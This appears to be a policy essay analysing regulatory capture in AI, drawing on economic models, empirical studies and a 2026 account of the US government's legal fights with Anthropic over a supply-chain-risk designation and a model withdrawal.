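Some of his evidence is striking. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the trains. States tended to set looser weight limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, on which trucks competed less well. But he admitted that his tests on occupational licensing gave weak results, and according to a critique in ProMarket, he overclaimed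 when he wrote that industries acquire their regulation "as a rule".

In those licensing results, states with a lot of livestock were slower to license vets, apparently because livestock farmers were organised customers who would have paid the higher fees. AI companies also sell to organised customers, including banks and software firms. A rule that kept new AI developers out would raise those customers' costs, and they could afford lobbyists to oppose it. A campaign to have no rules at all would mostly face opposition from the general public, which is less organised. Stigler's reasoning therefore predicts weak AI rules at least as readily as the entry barriers he is famous for.

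People don't necessarily get involved in policy because they have more to lose. Someone who thinks AI might kill her family has far more at stake than someone who stands to lose $3, but her letter is no more likely to change the law than theirs.

### The price of an agency's silence

Stigler mostly treated the government as a single seller of favours. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) separated the legislature, which sets the policy, from the agency that investigates the firm on its behalf. The firm knows more about itself than either does. Sometimes the agency finds evidence that the legislature would use against the firm. The agency can hide such evidence but can't invent it.

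The firm will pay the agency to stay silent, up to the amount that disclosure would cost the firm, but disguising the payment wastes some of it. To keep the agency honest, the legislature must therefore reward a truthful report by at least as much as the agency could receive for silence. If disclosure would cost the firm $10 million and disguising a payment wastes 40% of it, the agency could receive at most $6 million, so the reward must be at least $6 million.

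A legislature can limit regulatory capture by making secret payments to regulators harder or by reducing what firms stand to lose from regulation. Laffont and Tirole emphasise the second method in the 1991 version of *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. They conclude that the threat of capture should lead a legislature to lower interest groups' stakes in regulation, for example by giving regulated firms weaker financial incentives.

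Reducing the stakes of a test result is awkward advice for AI, because it would mean a milder response to a dangerous model. But companies would pay most to corrupt an agency that has the power to stop such a model. If a bad result means a month's delay that costs a developer $200 million, the agency's silence is worth up to $120 million on the same assumptions. If it means cancelling a product worth $5 billion, silence is worth up to $3 billion, and no government will pay its testers that much to be honest.

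Laffont and Tirole also disagreed with Stigler about who wins. In their model, willingness to pay matters, but a group also has more power when it benefits from keeping the legislature ignorant, because an agency can hide evidence but can't invent it. An AI company that wants a bad test result hidden is therefore in a better position than a rival that wants the agency to report a danger that doesn't exist.

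Companies are more likely to reward regulators with a job than with cash. A job offer is legal, so very little of its value is lost. The evidence is mixed on whether such offers corrupt regulators. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* cites research in which companies often preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, presumably because those regulators knew their work. But it also cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to the industry in their last year in office.

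A complete ban on regulators moving to industry jobs would make recruitment harder for an agency that already pays less than the companies. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) argues for a conditional restriction instead. In the paper's model, this restriction can deter capture while leaving skilled regulators some chance of a good private job afterwards.

### What experts, reporters and public comments reveal

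These models explain how capture could happen. Finding out whether it has happened to AI policy is harder, because most of the relevant conversations are private.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts who might have seen industry influence policy. The experts were mostly in the United States and included a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered.

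Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, influence over academics in 10, and the selective release of information in nine. Only four named donations and gifts as important at the time. One person with experience in Congress said companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where an official may have a good objection but the company has all the numbers, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

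Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to hurt competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other said that AI developers weren't trying to protect a market because they had not yet made much money from their products. That reason is out of date, since the leading developers now have very large businesses to protect.

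Most of the experts also didn't think that US policy had been captured, even though they worried about industry influence. Seventeen interviews can't settle the question, and the list of mechanisms may have prompted some of the answers.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology and "playing victim". They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The two most common mechanisms outside public messaging were disregarding existing laws and interpreting them in self-serving ways.

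The number 249 doesn't measure how much capture there is. Twenty-five of the 100 articles came from a collection the researchers built while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, which suggests that the results depend heavily on who picks the articles. Reporters also write about what they can discover and what readers will find interesting, so a private meeting that stopped a rule may go unreported even though one public quarrel can produce dozens of stories.

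The coding also involved a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 they agreed on no mechanisms before discussing it. Several of the mechanisms wouldn't count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company that breaks copyright law, for example, hasn't changed the law. Birhane and colleagues say they aren't measuring the extent of capture or its effects on regulation.

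The articles are more useful as a record of what companies and their allies argue in public. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a country not to fall behind. None of the 11 recurring arguments calls for binding rules. (The coders were looking for arguments that excuse capture, so they might not have recorded a company's plea for strict licensing.)

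US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule, and some scholars fear that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material. A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each comment cited.

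Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those of equal length from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses did not cite themselves unusually often. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, of which 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

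This is good evidence against the idea that AI companies overwhelm regulators with research in public comments, but weaker evidence that they lack an information advantage. A company's most valuable information is what it knows about its own unreleased models, which it has no need to cite. A company might also cite little because it expects officials to listen anyway. Tran and colleagues couldn't measure whether the comments changed anything, but they cite earlier research on other rules that found businesses had disproportionate influence on the final text.

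### No rules, or rules that keep rivals out

The available evidence on AI mostly suggests that companies want weaker rules. California's SB 1047 was a good test because it would have put safety duties only on developers of the largest models, so a company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals had little to gain from it. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that large parts of the tech industry fought even this narrow bill as hard as they could. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

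Companies also change what they ask for. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that the government license powerful AI models, which is close to what Stigler would have predicted. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or licensing may have become less attractive once it looked like a real possibility for OpenAI.

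The older worry that regulation favours big firms still has some merit. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that even a rule that improves safety can have this effect. Large drug companies can more easily pay for the trials that regulators require, and many small American banks closed after the reforms of 2010 made compliance more expensive. If an AI safety law costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue loses 10% of it, while one with $50 billion loses 0.01%. Exempting small developers removes most of this effect, and the main American proposals exempt them.

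Capture can also push policy in directions that fit neither description. One interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does. The company would then face no new costs, while its competitors would have to catch up. To the public, the company would appear to welcome regulation, and the law may even improve safety at companies that lag behind, but it would also let the leading company decide how much safety the law requires.

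Companies have also tried to shift duties onto others by pressing governments to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in hiring or medicine, instead of the underlying general models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyzes a game between the developer of a general model and a specialist firm that adapts it. In this game, imposing a weak safety standard on only the specialist can make the product less safe than it would be with no regulation.

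An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Without a rule, the developer puts in four units of safety because it doubts the specialist will do much, and the specialist adds two, for a total of six. If the law requires the specialist to bring the total to at least five, the developer puts in only two because it knows the specialist must make up any shortfall. The specialist then adds three and stops at the legal minimum of five, one less than without the rule. In the paper's model, suitable standards for both firms avoid this and can make the product better as well as safer.

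Companies can use safety research to argue against binding rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, point out that companies describe their tests of dangerous abilities as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety policies. But when lawmakers propose legal requirements, the same companies may describe the science as too young. In its response to SB 1047, Anthropic cited the field's "nascency" as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively or too early. OpenAI used similar language in 2023, when it urged the government to help the science mature.

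The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's own decisions and still be too unreliable to write into a statute that will last twenty years. Yew and Judge warn that officials who judge a safety measure only by its stated purpose may not notice that it is also preventing a law from being passed. They don't say that the tests are useless or the researchers insincere. The warning is fair, but it would be easy to take it too far and treat every improvement in safety as a trick.

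Dickinson cites the philosopher Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), which attributes the risk of capture in AI to rapid innovation, companies' superior knowledge and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Frontier AI plainly has all three, and Dickinson takes them as a reason to be wary of new AI laws. But if companies mostly want weak rules, the danger is corrosive capture, and having no law doesn't prevent that.

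### The charge that safety is the strategy

Some people think AI companies warn of catastrophe to win rules that favour them. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said he was afraid of what AI might become. Sacks argued that frightened politicians would pass rules that hurt start-ups and protected Anthropic from competition.

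Dario Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to damage them. The company had also supported a Californian transparency law whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These points answer the claim about start-ups well, but they answer the broader suspicion less well, because Anthropic could still benefit from a law that made its larger rivals adopt practices it already had. Timothy Noah makes a related complaint from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026). He thinks regulation is needed but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

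Amodei's sincerity matters less than people on both sides seem to think, because a company can push for good or harmful policies whether it is sincere or cynical.

The R Street Institute makes a version of the charge that doesn't require anyone to be lying. It borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, who both support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists think drinking is wrong and provide the moral argument for the ban, while the bootleggers profit because it gives them customers. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists.

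The story of the bootleggers and Baptists is a useful reminder to look for whoever profits from a rule, but it doesn't settle whether the Baptists are right about drink. It also fits the fight over SB 1047 poorly, because most of the leading companies that might have wanted the bill to protect themselves opposed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta were all against it, while Elon Musk supported it and Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

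In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, was using the Horizon Institute for Public Service to pay for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices. Critics said this steered Congress towards focusing on distant catastrophes and towards licensing schemes that would favour the leading companies. Defenders of such fellowships answer that Congress badly lacks technical staff, and that the offices choose the fellows and direct their work.

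An office can choose freely from a list of candidates and still be influenced by whoever wrote the list. The same applies to industry, which also pays for technical staff in government, according to Wei and colleagues' interviewees. One interviewee with experience in Congress thought the extra expertise made offices less likely to adopt the most extreme forms of regulation. Industry-funded experts may therefore be making Congress too lenient, while people accuse the other funded experts of making it too strict.

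A foundation can't capture a regulator in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because it isn't the regulated industry. But Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the distinction less clear. In either case, the sensible remedy is for Congress to pay for its own experts and, until it does, to disclose who pays for the experts on loan to it.

### Money for elections

Lobbying on AI grew quickly after ChatGPT made the subject popular. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose 120% in 2023. Industry had hired 85% of them.

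Since then the companies and their investors have moved into elections. The biggest fund opposed to strict AI rules is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend without limit as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta set up super PACs of its own. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, the former congressman who predicted major legislation within months, helps run the group.

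On those figures, the side that wants lighter rules started with about six times as much money. Much of the money on both sides comes from the AI industry. Stigler's five firms all wanted the same thing, but AI companies are paying to defeat each other's candidates. That gives the public some protection, since each side has a reason to expose what the other is doing, though neither side necessarily wants what the public wants.

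Election wins and losses are a poor guide to what this money buys. A fund can build an impressive record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. It can also change votes in Congress without spending anything, if members believe it will spend money to defeat them. Andreessen Horowitz hadn't yet had to defeat anyone when it announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology, but one of Wei and colleagues' experts said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

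Individual donors matter too. Birhane and colleagues note that Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, gave about $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Musk had many interests besides AI, so the donations are hard to connect to any particular AI policy.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described the bill and the reaction to it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the bill, outside evaluators would examine AI models, but they wouldn't need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

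Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Each term has a respectable argument behind it and an obvious benefit to Anthropic. One would require the government to persuade a judge before suspending a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend it first and give full reasons later. Going to court first would protect Anthropic from another order like the one of June 2026, and it would protect every other developer from a secretary with a grudge. But evidence about a new model is often ambiguous and judges have no engineers of their own, so the model might stay in use because the government can't prove in time that a catastrophe is imminent.

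Not licensing evaluators involves a similar trade-off. An official could not exclude an inconvenient evaluator by refusing it a licence, as the under secretary could under the FRONTIER Act, but there would also be no licence to revoke if an evaluator were careless.

The clause on state laws is the hardest to defend. One national standard has the benefit of saving companies from following many different ones. But if that standard is weak, overriding stricter state laws leaves people with less protection than before, as happened with state mortgage laws before the financial crisis.

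The bill doesn't amount to capture, because Congress hasn't passed it and it hasn't changed any policy. If Anthropic were spreading fear to keep rivals out, as Sacks alleged, we would expect it to ask for a powerful licensing agency, but its draft would have given the government less control than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic may have been asking for what it thought this Congress and White House would accept, so the draft might not show its ideal law. Still, the text gives more support to critics who feared weak rules than to those who feared a cartel.

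The episode also shows a limit to Stigler's argument. His 330 million people don't notice a rule that costs each of them $3, but here a few organised safety groups noticed within days and got the company to promise a change. They could do so only because somebody leaked the bill. The promise can be judged by whether the new wording lets states demand more of developers than the federal law does.

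## How the US government has used its power over AI companies

Anthropic's leaked bill would have required the government to persuade a judge before it could block a model, and the company had practical reasons to want that. By October 2026, Anthropic had been suing the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, for seven months. In June, a letter from the commerce secretary had led Anthropic to take two of its models offline.

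### A quarrel over contract terms

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began. American intelligence and defence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic let its military customers use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but its terms banned using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department raised no security concern about either ban at the time. It gave the company a top-secret clearance while both were in force, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

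That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted to.

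At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to the armed forces and the second treats it as essential to them.

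Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the changeover. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. A formal designation followed in early March. Anthropic is still the only American company to have received one, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

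The government gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary in the department. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it wanted to constrain the department beyond what the law required, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also complained that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation, from media reports in the court record, as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and nobody disputes that, before the designation, Amodei told the department the company had no objection to that use.

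Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department's position, arguing that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential technology creates uncertainty for the people who rely on it. That worry is reasonable, since a commander might learn of a supplier's objections during a battle. But it is a reason to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed the department's right to do that. As the legal blog Notice & Comment observes, the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but instead chose a law it rarely uses.

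### The same facts under two laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The first, section 3252, grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Their definitions of a supply-chain risk look alike but differ in ways that turned out to matter:

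| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
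| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

In the California case, Lin ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company didn't meet section 3252's definition of a risk. By then the department had largely given up its main technical argument, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude while the military was using it. Anthropic can't change or shut down a copy of Claude that it has handed over, or see what the department asks Claude. The department also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

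Officials also acted in ways that people who really feared sabotage were unlikely to. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, and news reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it.

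Lin set aside the designation, Hegseth's order to contractors and the steps other agencies had taken to obey Trump. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department had already backed away from the broadest part of the ban, telling the court that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 act requires no bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using an old version for ever. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for campaigning for AI regulation.

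Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She inferred from words such as "sabotage" in the same list that Congress had deceptive and subversive acts in mind, and she thought that a supplier who openly enforces its contract commits no such act. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

The majority's point about new versions is correct, but it applies to every developer, since any of them could train its next model to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic stood out because it said openly which uses it would refuse. If open refusal makes a company a security risk, suppliers have a reason to hide their reservations, and the military will know less about the products it depends on. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes the related argument that the ruling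 treats honest licence terms as hostile acts. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, had supported Anthropic in the case.

Nearly everyone else who filed a brief also sided with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists supporters that include retired officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's own AI plan, joined another of the briefs for Anthropic. Thayer filed the only brief listed for the department. The list shows that the alarm spread well beyond Anthropic's allies on AI safety, though it doesn't establish who was right about the law.

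The two courts disagree mainly about motive. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. Even on motive, the judges were reviewing different actions. Lin had to consider Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement as well as the designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the department's decision to exclude Claude from its own supply chain. An official could make that decision because of the contract and still order a boycott out of anger.

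Claude is still barred from the Defense Department's systems, but the wider ban is no longer in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against an earlier injunction in the California case was also still pending in October.

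### The letter that took two models offline

Anthropic had announced in April that it would not release Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave access to about 40 organisations, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). In June it released Fable, a public version with extra safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived within days, on the evening of 12 June.

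R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* (2026) explains that the ban on foreign nationals applied wherever they were, so it covered a French engineer in California as well as one in Paris. A company that sells access over the internet can't easily check its users' citizenship, which is probably why Anthropic cut off everybody.

Gold reports that the administration said it was worried that people could get around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the response was overblown and had no basis in technical facts. Part of the warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which Axios reports had raised concerns about the company's safety with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. An investor has little reason to invent a problem that would cost it money, though Amazon also sells its own models.

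Lutnick signed the letter, but accounts of who persuaded him rest mostly on unnamed sources. Transformer describes a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. In this account, Lutnick mattered less than some of the others, although his department had the legal power. CAISI seems to have examined the model days before the order, but its findings apparently had little effect on the outcome.

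The same kind of contest ended the ban. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, and CAISI's director held technical meetings with the company. Meanwhile, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for terms friendlier to industry. Gold reports that the dispute was eventually resolved and both models were widely released, but doesn't say what either side gave up.

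Lutnick could act this quickly because export-control law gives him wide discretion. The main statute, passed in 2018, exempts most export decisions from the usual requirements to invite public comment and from the usual route for challenging an agency in court. Congress included these exemptions so that officials could stop a shipment of sensitive equipment before it left the country. The same law allowed the government to withdraw a product from its own citizens without publishing any evidence.

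The order may have been another punishment, but on the public evidence improvisation explains the episode at least as well. The order hit Anthropic, which Trump had denounced in February, and no other company received a formal ban. But at about the same time, the White House also asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model only to government-approved partners, which suggests that officials were worried about the technology as well as about Anthropic. The people who helped reopen access were also among the most senior in the administration.

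People with very different views on regulation criticized the intervention. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took it as further evidence that the country needs a stable regulatory system. According to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026), Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who generally oppose AI regulation, argued that even readers who disliked Anthropic's politics should object to the escalation of government intervention. The digital-rights lawyers Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

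### A testing office that stopped publishing

CAISI's troubles began earlier, in February 2025, when news reports based on unnamed sources said that NIST, its parent institute, was preparing to dismiss up to 500 recently hired employees as part of government-wide cuts, and that the AI office expected to lose people. NIST dismissed far fewer. In March, WIRED reported that new agreements with the office's outside research partners no longer mentioned AI safety and included a request to help reduce "ideological bias" in models. This is close to what Ball feared when he objected to a government deciding which values AI systems may have. By August 2026 the office had roughly 30 staff.

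The evidence for what happened next varies in quality:

| Event | Evidence | Government's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025: the administration takes "safety" out of the office's name | Public announcement | Lutnick said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation |
| April 2026: the Commerce Department replaces Collin Burns as director within days of choosing him | The department confirmed the change but not the alleged motive | It had decided on a different direction, and his replacement, Chris Fall, had the scientific leadership the office needed |
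| May 2026: the department deletes its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | The deletion was public. Unnamed sources said the White House requested it | None in public. In private, the sources said, the White House warned of a conflict with a planned executive order |
| June 2026: officials tell CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models | Unnamed sources | A spokeswoman said that AI policy was a "whole-of-government effort" |
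| Autumn 2026: officials ask staff to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials | The White House did not answer specific questions |

The basic facts about Burns are in dispute. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. Mitchell, whose article gives the department's side, writes that Burns was still completing his paperwork when the department chose Fall. In both accounts, the government selected a respected researcher and dropped him within days, during its fight with his former employer. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

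CAISI kept testing models after the deletion in May, so the agreements seem to have survived. But its standing fell. The executive order of 2 June gave the job of measuring models' cyber abilities to other agencies and didn't mention CAISI, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* points out. Gold's sources said officials had also told the office to stop communicating with the public and to stay away from meetings with other agencies.

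There is an innocent explanation for some of this, though it fits the summer much better than the autumn. A White House about to announce a new testing system might not want a small office to announce a different one first, and could reasonably ask the office to hold its reports for a few weeks while agencies settled who would do what. But the order's main deadlines had passed by 1 August, and in November ABC News still described the office as having stopped publishing. The one assessment CAISI published in July was of a Chinese model.

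Secrecy about tests of American models benefits companies whose products do badly in them, but that doesn't mean the companies asked for it. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who told the office to stop and calls the executive order a win for Bessent. Officials competing for authority could have caused all of this without any lobbying.

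Critics of the arrangement reported in November told ABC News that White House officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June give that view some support. CAISI tested Anthropic's model but had little influence, while people with access to the president decided what would happen. They might at least have listened to CAISI if it had reported to the White House.

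But the office's influence inside the White House benefits the public much less if its results stay there. A president who dislikes a finding can ignore it, and nobody outside would know it existed. Congress could let the office advise the president and also require it to publish its results on a fixed schedule, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. The current bills to establish CAISI in law would be an obvious place for this rule.

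### Business interests and chip sales

So far the alleged motives have been anger, rivalry and fear. Newspapers have also reported allegations about money.

The most serious cases concern the United Arab Emirates. In September 2025 the New York Times described two deals that overlapped in time and involved some of the same people. In one, MGX, an investment fund chaired by the Emirati royal Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, agreed in May 2025 to buy a stake in a cryptocurrency exchange using $2 billion of digital dollars issued by World Liberty Financial. The families of Donald Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff helped to found World Liberty, a cryptocurrency company. A company that issues digital dollars holds real dollars to back them and keeps the interest, which on $2 billion at 4% is $80 million a year.

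About two weeks later, the administration agreed in principle to let the Emirates buy hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips. Some would go to G42, a technology company that Tahnoon also chairs. The Biden administration had restricted such sales, partly because it feared that China would get the chips or access to their computing power.

The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that, four days before Trump's inauguration, investors backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million.

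World Liberty said that the investment was not linked to chip policy and that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in it. Trump said he hadn't known about the investment and that his sons handled the family business. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. The Times wrote that it had found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other.

Sacks and others publicly justified the chip sales by arguing that if American companies didn't supply the Gulf, Chinese ones eventually would. Nvidia also wanted to sell the chips. The decision therefore has at least three possible explanations, which could all be partly true: sincere policy, ordinary industry lobbying and officials' private gain. Conflict-of-interest rules exist because outsiders can rarely separate such motives afterwards, but the criminal law that bars officials from decisions affecting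 their own finances doesn't apply to the president.

Sacks faced a separate allegation about his own investments. In November 2025 the Times counted 708 holdings in technology companies, at least 449 of them with ties to AI, and reported that his policies could help many of these firms. Ethics waivers allowed him to work on AI policy while keeping some of his investments. His spokeswoman called the claim of a conflict of interest false, and said that he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money.

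The count of 449 companies is less informative than it looks, because almost every software company claimed to use AI by 2025 and the count doesn't show how much any of them was worth to Sacks. But the waivers left the public relying on the White House to judge whether its own adviser's remaining stakes were too small to matter. Sacks has since moved to the president's council of science advisers. Trump has asked that council for a report on the risks of AI, according to the White House statement quoted by ABC News.

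### Would an AI law have made a difference?

Sceptics of regulation can cite this record as evidence that officials will misuse whatever power over AI they get. Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, draws the more careful conclusion that limits on the government's power to punish AI companies are as urgent as limits on the companies. Cato also joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

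People who want an AI law reply that Congress had created no powers for governing AI, so Hegseth and Lutnick used procurement and export laws written for other problems. Those laws have loose definitions and require little explanation from officials. On this view, a proper AI statute would have specified what officials could do, when, and on what evidence.

The supply-chain case is a good test of part of that reply, because judges reviewed the same dispute under two differently worded laws. Anthropic won under the law that used the words "adversary" and "subvert", and lost under the one that used "any person" and "manipulate". The judges were different too, which surely mattered, but Katsas accepted Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the wording seems to explain part of the difference. Officials who want to punish a company will look for the most loosely worded power available, so careful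 drafting in one statute helps less if another stays vague.

However, an AI safety law wouldn't have prevented the designation. The government acted as a customer in a dispute with a supplier, and nothing in the FRONTIER Act would stop it from doing so again. A better remedy was in next year's defence bill, which, as of July, would have barred the department from designating an American company merely for declining contract terms, according to the *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

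The sceptics are probably right about the motive in this case, at least if one accepts Lin's findings about Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. But keeping the government out of AI regulation would not have protected Anthropic. No AI regulator took part in the designation, and a country with no AI laws would still have a defence department that buys software. The Constitution and a judge willing to enforce it protected the company, to the extent that anything did. Lin issued her first injunction 27 days after the announcements.

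That protection is slow, which is a serious weakness. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the department's decision while it considered the case, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. Anthropic had given the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It then waited until September for a ruling, which went against it. A large company can survive such a delay, but a start-up with one big government customer might give in immediately, and no court record would show that it had.

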